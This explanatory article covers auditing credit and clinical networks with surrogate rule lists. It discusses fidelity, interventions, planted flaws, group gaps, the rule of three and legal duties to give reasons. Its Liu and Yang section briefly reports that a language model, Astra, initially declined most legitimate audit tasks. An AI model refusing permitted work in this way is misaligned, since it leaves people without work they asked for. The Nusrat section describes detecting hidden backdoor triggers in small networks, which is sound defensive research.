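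Rules that change from sample to sample are good evidence that rival lists match the network about equally well, but stable rules are only weak evidence that no rival exists. If the file lacks job tenure, for example, every new sample will produce the same rule about age in its place. An analyst can search for rivals by removing each important input in turn, refitting the list and recording how much fidelity falls. If it falls only slightly, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the network uses that input or a substitute.

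### Changing the inputs

Interventions test reliance on an input directly, and they can test interactions too. In the lender's three-rule surrogate, missed payments and high debt raise the log-odds by 1.4 together and have no effect separately. The auditor can check this by sending four versions of one applicant to the network, with zero or three missed payments and with debt at 30% or 45% of income. Suppose the scores are:

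| | Debt 30% | Debt 45% |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Three missed payments | −2.0 | −0.9 |

Missed payments alone add 0.4 and high debt alone adds 0.5. Both together add 1.5, so the interaction is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.6. The network has the interaction, but at less than half the strength the rule suggests, and it also has two separate effects that the surrogate lacks. One applicant's result is weak evidence about other applicants, so the auditor would repeat the test for many.

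One changed decision is enough to prove that the network uses an input. Showing that it practically ignores one takes more queries, and He and colleagues provide a lower limit on how many. To establish a claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, an experiment needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Here $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the actual system from the nearest one for which the claim is false. Take the claim that changing an applicant's age alters fewer than 1% of decisions, and suppose that in fact it alters none. The nearest system that would make the claim false changes 1% of decisions, so $D^* = -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor needs about 300 altered applicants. If the experiment would give identical results for a system that makes the claim false, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough.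 That is the position of an auditor with a fixed file in which age and tenure always coincide.

The altered applicants also have to be possible, because a network's response to a combination that never occurred in training may be arbitrary and does not affect any real customer. In the example, the two unusual combinations of age and tenure occur 250 times each, so the altered applicants resemble real ones. When inputs are more strongly correlated, the auditor may have to make smaller changes or report that the question has no practical answer.

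### Four criteria used together

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* combines its three measures of agreement with an intervention. It examines pretrained networks that read a table of labelled rows and then classify new rows without further training. For TabPFNv2, the proposed rule is a vote in which each labelled row is weighted by the attention it receives in the tenth of 12 layers. For TabICLv2, the proposed rule chooses the class whose average internal representation is closest to that of the new row.

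The fourth criterion requires a rule to still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule. The vote met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets, and the nearest-average rule did so on 43. For a third model, Mitra, the vote failed because its accuracy was 4.5 percentage points below the model's, more than the three points allowed.

The vote worked on TabPFNv2's internal values and the nearest-average rule worked on TabICLv2's. Swapping the rules cut accuracy by 33 points for TabPFNv2 and 40 points for TabICLv2. Comparing the models' outputs alone would have given little hint of this difference, because they gave the same label in about 93% of cases.

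In the main intervention on TabPFNv2, the experimenters made the attention in the crucial layer uniform. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the largest class. This shows that the attention is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The paper acknowledges that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes. It describes its rules as simple, testable accounts of behaviour that "are not claims about internal computation".

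These rules refer to parts of a network, whereas a rule ensemble refers only to inputs, but an auditor can adapt the test. Shuffling all the inputs that the ensemble's rules do not mention should leave the network's decisions almost unchanged, and shuffling the inputs they do mention should change many decisions. The rule about applicants under 27 fails both parts of the test, because shuffling every input except age changes about 32% of the network's decisions and shuffling age changes none.

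## What an auditor can and cannot conclude from the rules

The rule about applicants under 27 is wrong about how the network makes its decisions, but an auditor who followed it up would still learn that the network refuses younger applicants much more often than older ones. What an auditor can conclude from a rule list therefore depends on whether the question is about which applicants the network refuses or how it reaches those decisions.

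An auditor may want to find faults, measure a disparity between groups, show that a particular fault is absent, or explain a decision about one person. A single confirmed example establishes a fault. To measure a disparity, the auditor has to know how far off the estimate could be. Showing that a fault is absent requires a claim about untested inputs. An explanation has to be right about the person it concerns, which high average fidelity does not guarantee.

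### Checking a suspicious rule

Suppose the lender's surrogate has a fourth rule, "five or more missed payments", with a weight of −0.6. An applicant with three missed payments and debt at 45% of income then has a predicted risk of 25%. An applicant with six missed payments and the same debt has a predicted risk of 15% and gets the loan. If the network also predicts a lower risk for the second applicant, it has a serious fault.

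The auditor can find out by querying the network. Suppose 200 past applicants have high debt and at least five missed payments. The auditor changes the number of missed payments to three, leaves everything else the same, and compares the network's new scores with the originals. If most of the scores go up, the fault is real. The surrogate's fidelity no longer matters, because all the scores come from the network. If the scores go down or stay the same, the rule was misleading, perhaps because people with many missed payments share some other feature that lowers their scores. This check takes only a few hundred queries, so even a surrogate with mediocre fidelity can be useful for finding possible faults.

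An auditor can conclude much less from not finding a fault in the rules. Suppose an error in the training data makes the network's log-odds 1.0 too low for 1% of applicants. With 10,000 applicants and $\lambda = 200$, as in the single-rule calculation for RuleFit, the lasso shrinks the weight of a rule with 1% support by 1.01. This is more than the 1.0 effect of the fault, so the rule that describes it gets a weight of zero and drops off the list.

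The omission barely lowers fidelity. If the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a surrogate that is perfect apart from this fault has an $R^2$ of 0.996. If the fault affects 6% of applicants, the $R^2$ is still 0.975. A fault can also be missing from the rules because they use a substitute for the input that matters, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment.

### A test with planted flaws

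Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models to see whether an auditor would find them. They had trained four kinds of model on 25 inputs, each for two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models $f$, they made three flawed copies by adding a function to the log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

In one copy, $\delta$ lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a group containing 6% to 13% of the patients, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. In another, it reversed an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, reduced the predicted risk of death. The third copy had a step of 1.0 at an arbitrary cut point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 167.

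GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models, three times each, with a tool that returned only predictions. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool. In each run, Astra wrote a surrogate and a list of problems. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a simpler surrogate of their own to each model:

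| Audited models | $R^2$ of Astra's surrogates | $R^2$ of the analysts' surrogates | Problems Astra reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 11.8 |

(An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs.)

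Astra's surrogates add up linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms of the form $\beta \max(x-k, 0)$, which are zero up to $k$ and linear above it, so they are not RuleFit ensembles. Only terms built entirely from yes/no inputs, such as a linear term in one or a product of two, are equivalent to rules. The surrogates are also long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analysts' version. Liu and Yang regard them as testable descriptions that a clinician could not read at a glance.

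Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

Liu and Yang wrote a script that searched for groups defined by up to three conditions, for established risk factors with the wrong sign, and for large steps. It found all 24 flaws. The comparison with Astra favours the script, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to generate itself. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who knows what to look for may need neither a language model nor a surrogate.

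Astra also reported 1,132 other problems, of which 81% were steps. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports by a procedure they had fixed in advance. They expected 10% to fail, but 655 (60%) did. A reported step, for example, passed only if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at the reported cut point. They attribute the failures to the check testing average behaviour, while most of the reports describe what a model does at one cut point or for one type of patient, and often give a small size. When they looked again, 412 of the failed reports described real effects smaller than 0.25, and 79 described effects that held for at least 5% of patients. They could not find the effects described in the other 164, which make up 15% of the checkable reports.

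Reported steps need even more caution when they come from a rule ensemble. Boosted trees have steps, so Astra's long lists for them were often correct. But a rule surrogate will have many steps even when the network it approximates is smooth. An auditor who reads "debt above 40% of income" should query the network at 38%, 39%, 41% and 42% before reporting that risk jumps at 40%.

The study does not show whether someone who read only the surrogates would have found the flaws, since Astra found them by querying and listed them separately. RuleFit seems well suited to two of the three kinds of flaw, because an underestimated group corresponds to a rule with a weight of −1.0 and a step corresponds to a rule with one condition. The reader would still have to recognize the rule as a fault, and a rule that subtracts 1.0 for women with visual loss looks much like the other rules to anyone who does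 not know stroke medicine.

A rule must also be among the candidates before the ensemble can select it. In their earlier study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. The network underestimated this group's log-odds of death by 1.6. Liu and Yang fitted an additive model to the network's predictions, then a three-level regression tree to the residuals. The tree missed the group and split on extreme values of a laboratory test instead. An exhaustive search over combinations of conditions found the group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70. RuleFit grows hundreds of varied trees and might do better than a single tree, but each one still chooses its splits one at a time.

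Astra initially declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks on such networks. One reason it gave was that nobody can call a group's predicted risk too low without something to compare it with. Liu and Yang agree that this is mathematically correct, and they got answers by instructing Astra to choose a reference itself. Likewise, a rule's weight of −1.0 is a fault only if it conflicts with a standard, such as the recorded outcomes, medical knowledge or the lender's own policy.

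### Comparing scores with outcomes

An auditor who has only a file of past scores cannot query the model to follow up a suspicious rule. In 2017, Tan and colleagues proposed using the recorded outcomes instead. They fitted a mimic model to the scores and an outcome model to the outcomes. Both models were sums of curves, one for each input, sometimes with added terms for pairs of inputs. They could then subtract one model's curve for age from the other's to see at which ages the scores and the outcomes differed.

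They first tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The New York score is a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by the police was carrying a weapon. It adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances, and the mimic model recovered exactly these weights and gave zero to everything else. The Chicago score is a police measure of the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and stated which eight the score used. The mimic model gave importance to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. These results are encouraging, but the New York score was easy to copy because it was a sum of three simple conditions.

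The method worked less well on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The mimic model assigned African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes seemed to justify. But its typical error in reproducing the score was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest did no better, and 3,000 additional scored cases reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

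Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked inputs that COMPAS uses, so they devised a test. If a missing input affects both the scores and the outcomes, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study. The test works with any kind of surrogate, including a rule ensemble. It can miss an input that influences the scores but does not help predict the outcomes, and an auditor would particularly want to know about such an input.

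A difference between the two models can have several causes. Only 3% of the people in the COMPAS file were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70, so both models had little data at those ages. COMPAS may also have a simpler form than the outcome model. The outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination, in which case agreeing with them does not prove that a model is fair. Tan and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause without further testing, and they present the method as a way to notice biases that nobody had thought to look for.

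A rule ensemble is a weighted sum of rules, so an auditor could fit one to the network's scores and another to the outcomes, using the same candidate rules, and subtract one set of weights from the other. But if some candidate rules overlap, the lasso might choose different ones in the two fits, and this would look like a difference between scores and outcomes. Comparing the two ensembles' predictions for the same applicants would avoid this problem.

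### Where two versions of a system differ

RuleFit has also helped engineers find out what an update changed. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a traffic simulator to compare the original version of InterFuser, a self-driving system, with one they had retrained on new data. Nobody can write down the correct behaviour for every traffic situation, so they tested relations that should always hold. For example, the car should slow down if they add a pedestrian in front of it. For each scenario, they measured how much more the updated version violated such a relation than the original did.

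They then fitted RuleFit to these differences, using 2,573 scenarios and allowing at most 30 rules. According to one rule, the update made things worse when the car was moving slowly and a pedestrian on its left was extremely close. The rules had about two conditions each. Their mean absolute error was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a random forest with more than 1,000 decision paths and 0.67 for boosted trees with more than 2,000.

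The short list was almost as accurate as the large models, but none of the three was very accurate. The average difference between the versions was 1.55 in the scenarios that the main search method found, so an error of 0.71 is substantial. Yousefizadeh and colleagues also report that every scenario with a difference satisfied at least one rule. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule and its opposite together cover every scenario.

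Four engineers from the industry rated the ten most important rules on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.0 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. They read the rules in plain English, after the researchers had translated conditions such as a threshold on the sine of a pedestrian's direction. The researchers did not ask them whether the rules were correct. Yousefizadeh and colleagues present the rules as starting points for investigation, not as diagnoses, which is what the evidence supports.

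Whenever a lender retrains its network, it could fit rules to the new score minus the old one. Describing the change this way may well be easier than describing either network. If retraining changed the scores only for people with less than a year in their jobs, one rule could describe the change even though neither network has a short description.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose the auditor wants to know how much more often the network refuses applicants over 60 (group $A$) than younger applicants (group $B$). Let $R_f(A)$ be the share of group $A$ that the network refuses, $R_g(A)$ the share that the surrogate refuses, and likewise for $B$. The gap is

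$$\Delta_f = R_f(A) - R_f(B)$$

for the network and $\Delta_g = R_g(A) - R_g(B)$ for the surrogate.

The two models can disagree about an applicant in two ways. Let $u_A$ be the share of group $A$ that only the surrogate refuses, and $v_A$ the share that only the network refuses. The disagreement rate in the group is then $d_A = u_A + v_A$, while the refusal rates differ by $u_A - v_A$. Subtracting the two gaps gives

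$$\Delta_g - \Delta_f = (u_A - v_A) - (u_B - v_B), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta_g - \Delta_f| \le d_A + d_B.$$

The surrogate's error in the gap is therefore at most the sum of its disagreement rates in the two groups. The equation on the left is a special case of a theorem by Balagopalan and colleagues, who prove that the error in the gap equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups.

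Mistakes in opposite directions within a group cancel. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on 20% of each group, but wrongly refuses as many people in each group as it wrongly approves, it gets the gap exactly right. The rule about applicants under 27 is an example of the worst case. It disagrees with the network on 12.5% of the younger applicants, always by refusing them, and on 3.1% of the others, always by approving them, so its gap of 100 points is too large by the sum of the two, 15.6 points.

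High overall fidelity does not guarantee that this error is small. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are over 60. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 500 applicants, and all of them could be over 60, a disagreement rate of 50% in that group. For example, the network might refuse 60% of the older applicants and 10% of the younger ones, while the surrogate refuses 10% of both. The network then has a 50-point gap in refusal rates, and the surrogate shows none. Cohen's kappa is 0.77 in this example, so correcting for chance agreement does little to reveal the problem. If the two groups were the same size, the error at 95% fidelity could be at most 10 points.

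Reporting fidelity by group solves this problem, but it also makes the surrogate unnecessary for measuring the gap. Anyone who can calculate the disagreement rates already has the network's decisions for both groups and can compare the refusal rates directly. If the applicants are a random sample, this comparison has sampling error. With the numbers above, a 95% interval for the gap extends about three points on each side. The bound is mainly useful to a reader who has a published rule list and its fidelity by group but no access to the network.

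The auditor also has to decide which gap to measure. A difference in refusal rates may come from differences in income or debt. To find out whether the network treats older people differently when their finances are the same, the auditor has to change the applicants' ages and query the network again. If the question concerns only people who would have repaid, the same bound applies with disagreement rates measured among those people, which requires repayment records. The rules can suggest which groups to compare, but the auditor should then measure the gap on applicants whose data were not used to fit the rules.

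*Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a provider who chooses the surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is while keeping fidelity high. The auditor, rather than the provider, should therefore fit the surrogate.

### Showing that a fault is absent

An auditor may want to certify that the network never refuses an applicant whom it would have approved at a younger age. The auditor draws $n$ applicants at random, lowers the age of everyone whom the network refuses, and finds no decision that changes. If the fault affects a share $p$ of all applicants, the chance of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is at least 5% as long as

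$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, the fault therefore affects fewer than $3/n$ of applicants. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 applicants the limit is 0.03%, which is still 300 people if the lender handles a million applications a year.

A clean result is especially weak evidence that a rare fault has become even rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for prompts that test language models for harmful output, but the arithmetic applies to any network. A clean result on 520 independent tests is 0.77 times as likely if the fault occurs once in 1,000 cases as if it occurs once in 2,000, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate.

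The limit of $3/n$ also requires independent tests, so ten altered versions of one applicant do not count as ten applicants. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection for vehicles, counts test cases in independent units for the same reason, and a unit can be an entire recorded sequence. It also notes that $3/n$ is the most favourable case, because a single failure raises the number of tests required. After one failure in $n$ tests, the upper limit is about $4.7/n$.

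The applicants must also come from the population that the claim is about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to drug side effects, including those within age and gender groups, where $n$ is the number of patients in the group. If only 40 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are over 80, the clean result limits the fault to about 7% of that group, not 0.03%.

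Finally, the auditor must be able to recognize the fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, an auditor who compares only decisions will not notice that older applicants get worse scores if those scores stay on the same side of the cut-off.

A short rule list can put an upper limit on how often the network makes a particular kind of decision, but the limit is loose. Adding up the weights in the lender's three-rule surrogate shows that it never refuses someone with no missed payments and debt at or below 20% of income. The network can therefore refuse such a person only where it disagrees with the surrogate, which at 95% fidelity could still be 5% of all applicants. An auditor who queries the network about 10,000 random applicants and finds no such refusal can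 lower the limit to 0.03% without the surrogate.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, show that it is much harder to clear a sound network than to find a fault. They trained small networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan should go to a physicist, according to a protocol with four rules. They planted flaws in 18 networks and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, without any tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of them. Of five sound networks, it cleared only two without prompting. It cleared a third when the experimenters forced it to answer, but described that verdict as tentative. It wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

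Liu and Yang saw something similar with queries. On models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. In 11 of those 21 runs, they could not find the first listed problem when they checked the model. When a model did have a planted flaw, the flaw was nearly always listed first, but someone using the list cannot tell whether the model has one.

The two flaws that Opus missed were hidden triggers. These networks had learned from their training data to approve certain faulty requests if the volume of the region to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Only about one random request in 400 meets these conditions, so a surrogate fitted to random requests would lose almost no fidelity by leaving out the trigger. When Opus could send up to 150 test requests but had no access to the weights, it found the trigger in one of three networks.

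Comparing each network's decisions with the protocol worked much better. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all 21 networks in their main test on about 400,000 requests outside the trigger range, which took 0.4 seconds. The healthy networks made at most three errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the others made more than 10,000. This was possible because the protocol gives the right answer for every request. A lender has no such protocol for who will repay, but it may have exact rules for parts of the job, such as a policy that a higher income must never count against an applicant. It can test a network against those rules in the same way. Even 400,000 tests do not cover every input, and only a proof for a whole region, like those from Thrun's method, can give an auditor certainty.

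### Explaining one person's decision

A rule can explain the network's refusal of an applicant only if the surrogate also refuses that applicant, and an auditor can check this with one query. In a simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues, people who relied on the explanations made less accurate decisions for some groups because fidelity differed between groups.

Even when the two models agree, the rule may not explain the network's output. The applicant with three missed payments, debt at 45% of income and a network score of −1.3 satisfies only $r_1$, which suggests that less debt would have helped. The auditor can test this by querying the network with debt at 39% and everything else unchanged. If the score falls below the cut-off of −1.39, say to −1.6 (a risk of 17%), the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the network would have approved the loan at that level of debt. This statement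 depends only on the network's outputs, so it is true whatever the surrogate's fidelity. If the score stays above the cut-off, that reduction alone would not have changed the decision, and the lender should not suggest that it would.

Here the rule helps the auditor choose which change to try first. With only five inputs, the auditor could try changing each one without a surrogate, but the rule would save more work in a system with 87 inputs, such as the one Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) examine in *Explainability Solution Space*. That system uses boosted trees to detect card fraud at a European bank. They recommend extracting surrogate rules weekly for compliance audits, and telling customers who dispute a blocked payment the smallest change that would have let it through. They rate rule extraction 5 out of 5 for auditability but 2 out of 5 for telling a person what to do, based on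 their reading of the literature and not on tests with auditors or customers.

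## Whether the rules should replace the network

If an auditor has to check every rule against the network, the lender might consider dropping the network and letting the rules make the decisions. Rudin (2018) argues for something close to this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, she wants organisations to use models that people can read, instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards.

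Her case against surrogates includes a dilemma. A surrogate that computes exactly what the network computes can replace the network, and any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and readers who cannot tell which cases those are have no good reason to trust any of its explanations.

### If the rules match the network

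Rudin infers that a network with a completely faithful explanation would itself be interpretable, but this is true only if the explanation is short enough to read. Lal and Mithal's exact list for a network with nine hidden units has 12,802 rules, and a lender that switched to such a list would gain little.

High fidelity is not enough to justify replacing the network with a short list of rules. The list may match the network on every available case and still differ on others, and the differences can matter more once the list makes the decisions. The rule "refuse applicants under 27" matched 95% of the decisions of a network that looks only at job tenure. If the lender adopted this rule, it would refuse people for being young, which the network never did. Among the 10,000 past applicants, the rule would have refused loans to 250 people under 27 whom the network approved because they had at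 least two years in their jobs.

An auditor usually can't replace the model, because the lender or its supplier decides that. Rudin explains that a supplier that charges for each prediction may refuse, because it could lose its profits if a free, readable model did equally well. Replacing the network also wouldn't help people it has already turned down, since any explanation of those decisions has to be about the network.

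### If the rules are only approximate

The 10% disagreement that Rudin describes is less of a problem for an auditor who can query the network, because one query is enough to check whether the network and the surrogate agree about a particular applicant. The query does not show whether they agree for the same reason. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well using a rule about race, even though the model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

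Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name suits a rule ensemble, and a summary can be useful without being right about every case. One of her own examples supports this. A network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. She writes that "even an explainable model", meaning a black box with a separate explanation, would have revealed the problem. An auditor could then have confirmed it on the network itself.

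Her objections are stronger when an organisation keeps a network and its surrogate in use for years. Staff then have two models to troubleshoot and still have to enter all the network's inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake. The lender's three rules use four inputs, which would reduce the figure to 4%, but only if the rules replaced the network.

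A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts that are not in the file. If a loan officer knows that an applicant has just paid off most of a debt, the officer can see from the rules that $r_1$ no longer holds and subtract 1.4 from the log-odds. To get an updated score from the network, the officer has to correct the input and run the model again, which isn't possible for a fact that has no column in the file, such as a signed contract for a better job.

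### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns. For example, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

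In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data. Correcting these errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

Vidal and Ferry also stress that many models with different structures often predict almost equally well, so an organisation can choose a readable one among them. But this does not hold for every dataset. In the *TT-Sparse* comparison, RuleFit nearly matched a strong network on reoffending data but did much worse than it on forest cover data.

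Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to decide when two models are equally good, and it would still force the lender to try readable models.

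### Rules distilled from a network or learned from outcomes

A lender that wants rules to make its decisions can fit them to the network's outputs or directly to the repayment records. *NeuroRule* compares the two approaches on public data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The networks had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. An evolutionary search started with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombined and altered those that agreed best with the network. The same search, under the name EVOTER, also learned rules directly from the recorded diagnoses.

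The networks trained only on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each data set. The remaining cases, which had extreme values, served as a test on unfamiliar data. The table gives accuracy on the actual diagnoses, averaged over the three splits:

| Data set | Test cases | Network | Distilled rules | Directly learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | familiar | 96.8% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| Breast cancer | extreme | 87.8% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
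| Heart disease | familiar | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| Heart disease | extreme | 74.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Diabetes | familiar | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Diabetes | extreme | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |

On familiar cases, the network was more accurate than the distilled rules in eight of nine comparisons (three data sets with three splits each), usually by a small margin. On extreme cases, the rules were more accurate in seven of nine.

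The second result is encouraging for a lender that expects unusual applicants, but the extreme cases came from the same data sets, not from other hospitals or later years. The results also vary a lot between splits. On the extreme breast cancer cases, the rules scored 90.9% and the network 75.9% when the network had trained on the middle 80%, but the network led 98.7% to 93.3% when it had trained on the middle 95%. The listed training settings include no penalty on large weights and no early stopping, both common safeguards against fitting noise, so a network trained with them might have done better on the extreme cases.

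Rules that are more accurate than the network are a better replacement for it, but they describe it less well because they must disagree with it on some cases. For example, two models with accuracies of 90.9% and 75.9% must disagree on at least 15% of cases.

Distilled rules were also more accurate than directly learned ones in 15 of 18 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. *NeuroRule* suggests that the network smooths out noise in the recorded diagnoses, which makes its outputs easier to learn from. However, these rule sets were long, averaging between 39 and 197 conditions. When the search also rewarded short rule sets, the distilled ones averaged between 1.5 and 14 conditions and were more accurate in only eight of 18 comparisons, with practically no average difference in accuracy.

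The advantage disappeared mainly because the directly learned rules improved. Rewarding shortness raised their accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for the distilled rules. This is probably because a short rule set has little room to fit noise, so it gains less from labels that the network has smoothed. These results give a lender that wants a readable list no reason to expect better predictions from distillation.

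*NeuroRule* also tested a search for when the original data are no longer available, using random inputs within each column's range and the network's outputs for them. On familiar cases, the resulting rules were less accurate than directly learned ones in all nine comparisons, by about three points on average. *NeuroRule* attributes this to regions with few training cases, where the network's answers are unreliable and the rules copy them.

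### Why copying helps some models and not others

Earlier evidence on whether distillation improves predictions is mixed. TREPAN's trees predicted outcomes better than ordinary trees on all four data sets, but the linear surrogate for insurance costs in *Faithful to What?* did worse than a linear model trained directly on the costs.

Noise may explain much of the difference. Suppose a group of applicants has a true default rate of 20%. If the lender has records for 60 of them, the observed rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With 6,000 records, the error falls to about 0.5 points. If the network's average prediction for the group is off by 2 points, it will typically be more accurate than the observed rate only when the lender has fewer than about 400 records.

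Decision trees keep dividing the data into smaller groups, where noise has more effect, so they can gain a lot from a network's labels. TREPAN gains more than most because it also generates new cases when a group becomes too small. A linear model estimates a few coefficients from all the rows, so noise affects it much less. Training it to copy a network therefore mostly passes on the network's errors, although part of the gap in the insurance example may be due to chance.

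The choice of cases used to query the network also matters. TREPAN uses real cases alongside generated ones, whereas *NeuroRule*'s test without the original data used random cases instead. A lender that distils rules for use in decisions should therefore keep its past applicants in the data and generate new ones that resemble them. It should also treat the network's predictions for refused applicants as guesses, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

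Fitting rules both ways takes little work, and the lender can then compare the accuracy of the two lists and the network on applicants from a later period. The lender also has to check which inputs the chosen list uses, because otherwise it could adopt a rule like the one about applicants under 27.

### Reasons owed to a refused applicant

The law may require a lender to give reasons even if no auditor asks. In the EU, the AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association,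 systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a refused loan could well qualify.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has a duty under Article 86. The European Commission explained this while the amendment was still a proposal, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

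The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already in service before the classification rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption means that a private lender that already uses its network and never redesigns it would owe no explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under other EU law, such as the data protection rules.

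In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, already entitle refused credit applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. As of 2025, the official commentary on Regulation B also required the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

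A surrogate alone could easily fail that standard. The rule and the network both refuse a 26-year-old with one year in the job, but if the lender gives age as the reason, it names a factor that the network did not use. Article 86 sets no explicit standard of accuracy, and Rudin noted a similar gap in the EU's data protection rules in 2018. Still, it is hard to see how a factor that played no part in a decision could be one of its main elements.

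The lender can avoid this problem by testing each reason that the rules suggest on the network itself, as an auditor would. It doesn't need a surrogate to explain the system's role in the procedure. It can state that the network estimates the risk of default and that the lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 20%.

If the rules had replaced the network, the reasons would come directly from the model that made the decision. For the applicant with three missed payments and debt at 45% of income, only $r_1$ holds. Without $r_1$, the score would fall from −1.1 to −2.5, a risk of about 8%, and the lender would approve the loan, so the reason for the refusal is the combination of missed payments and high debt.
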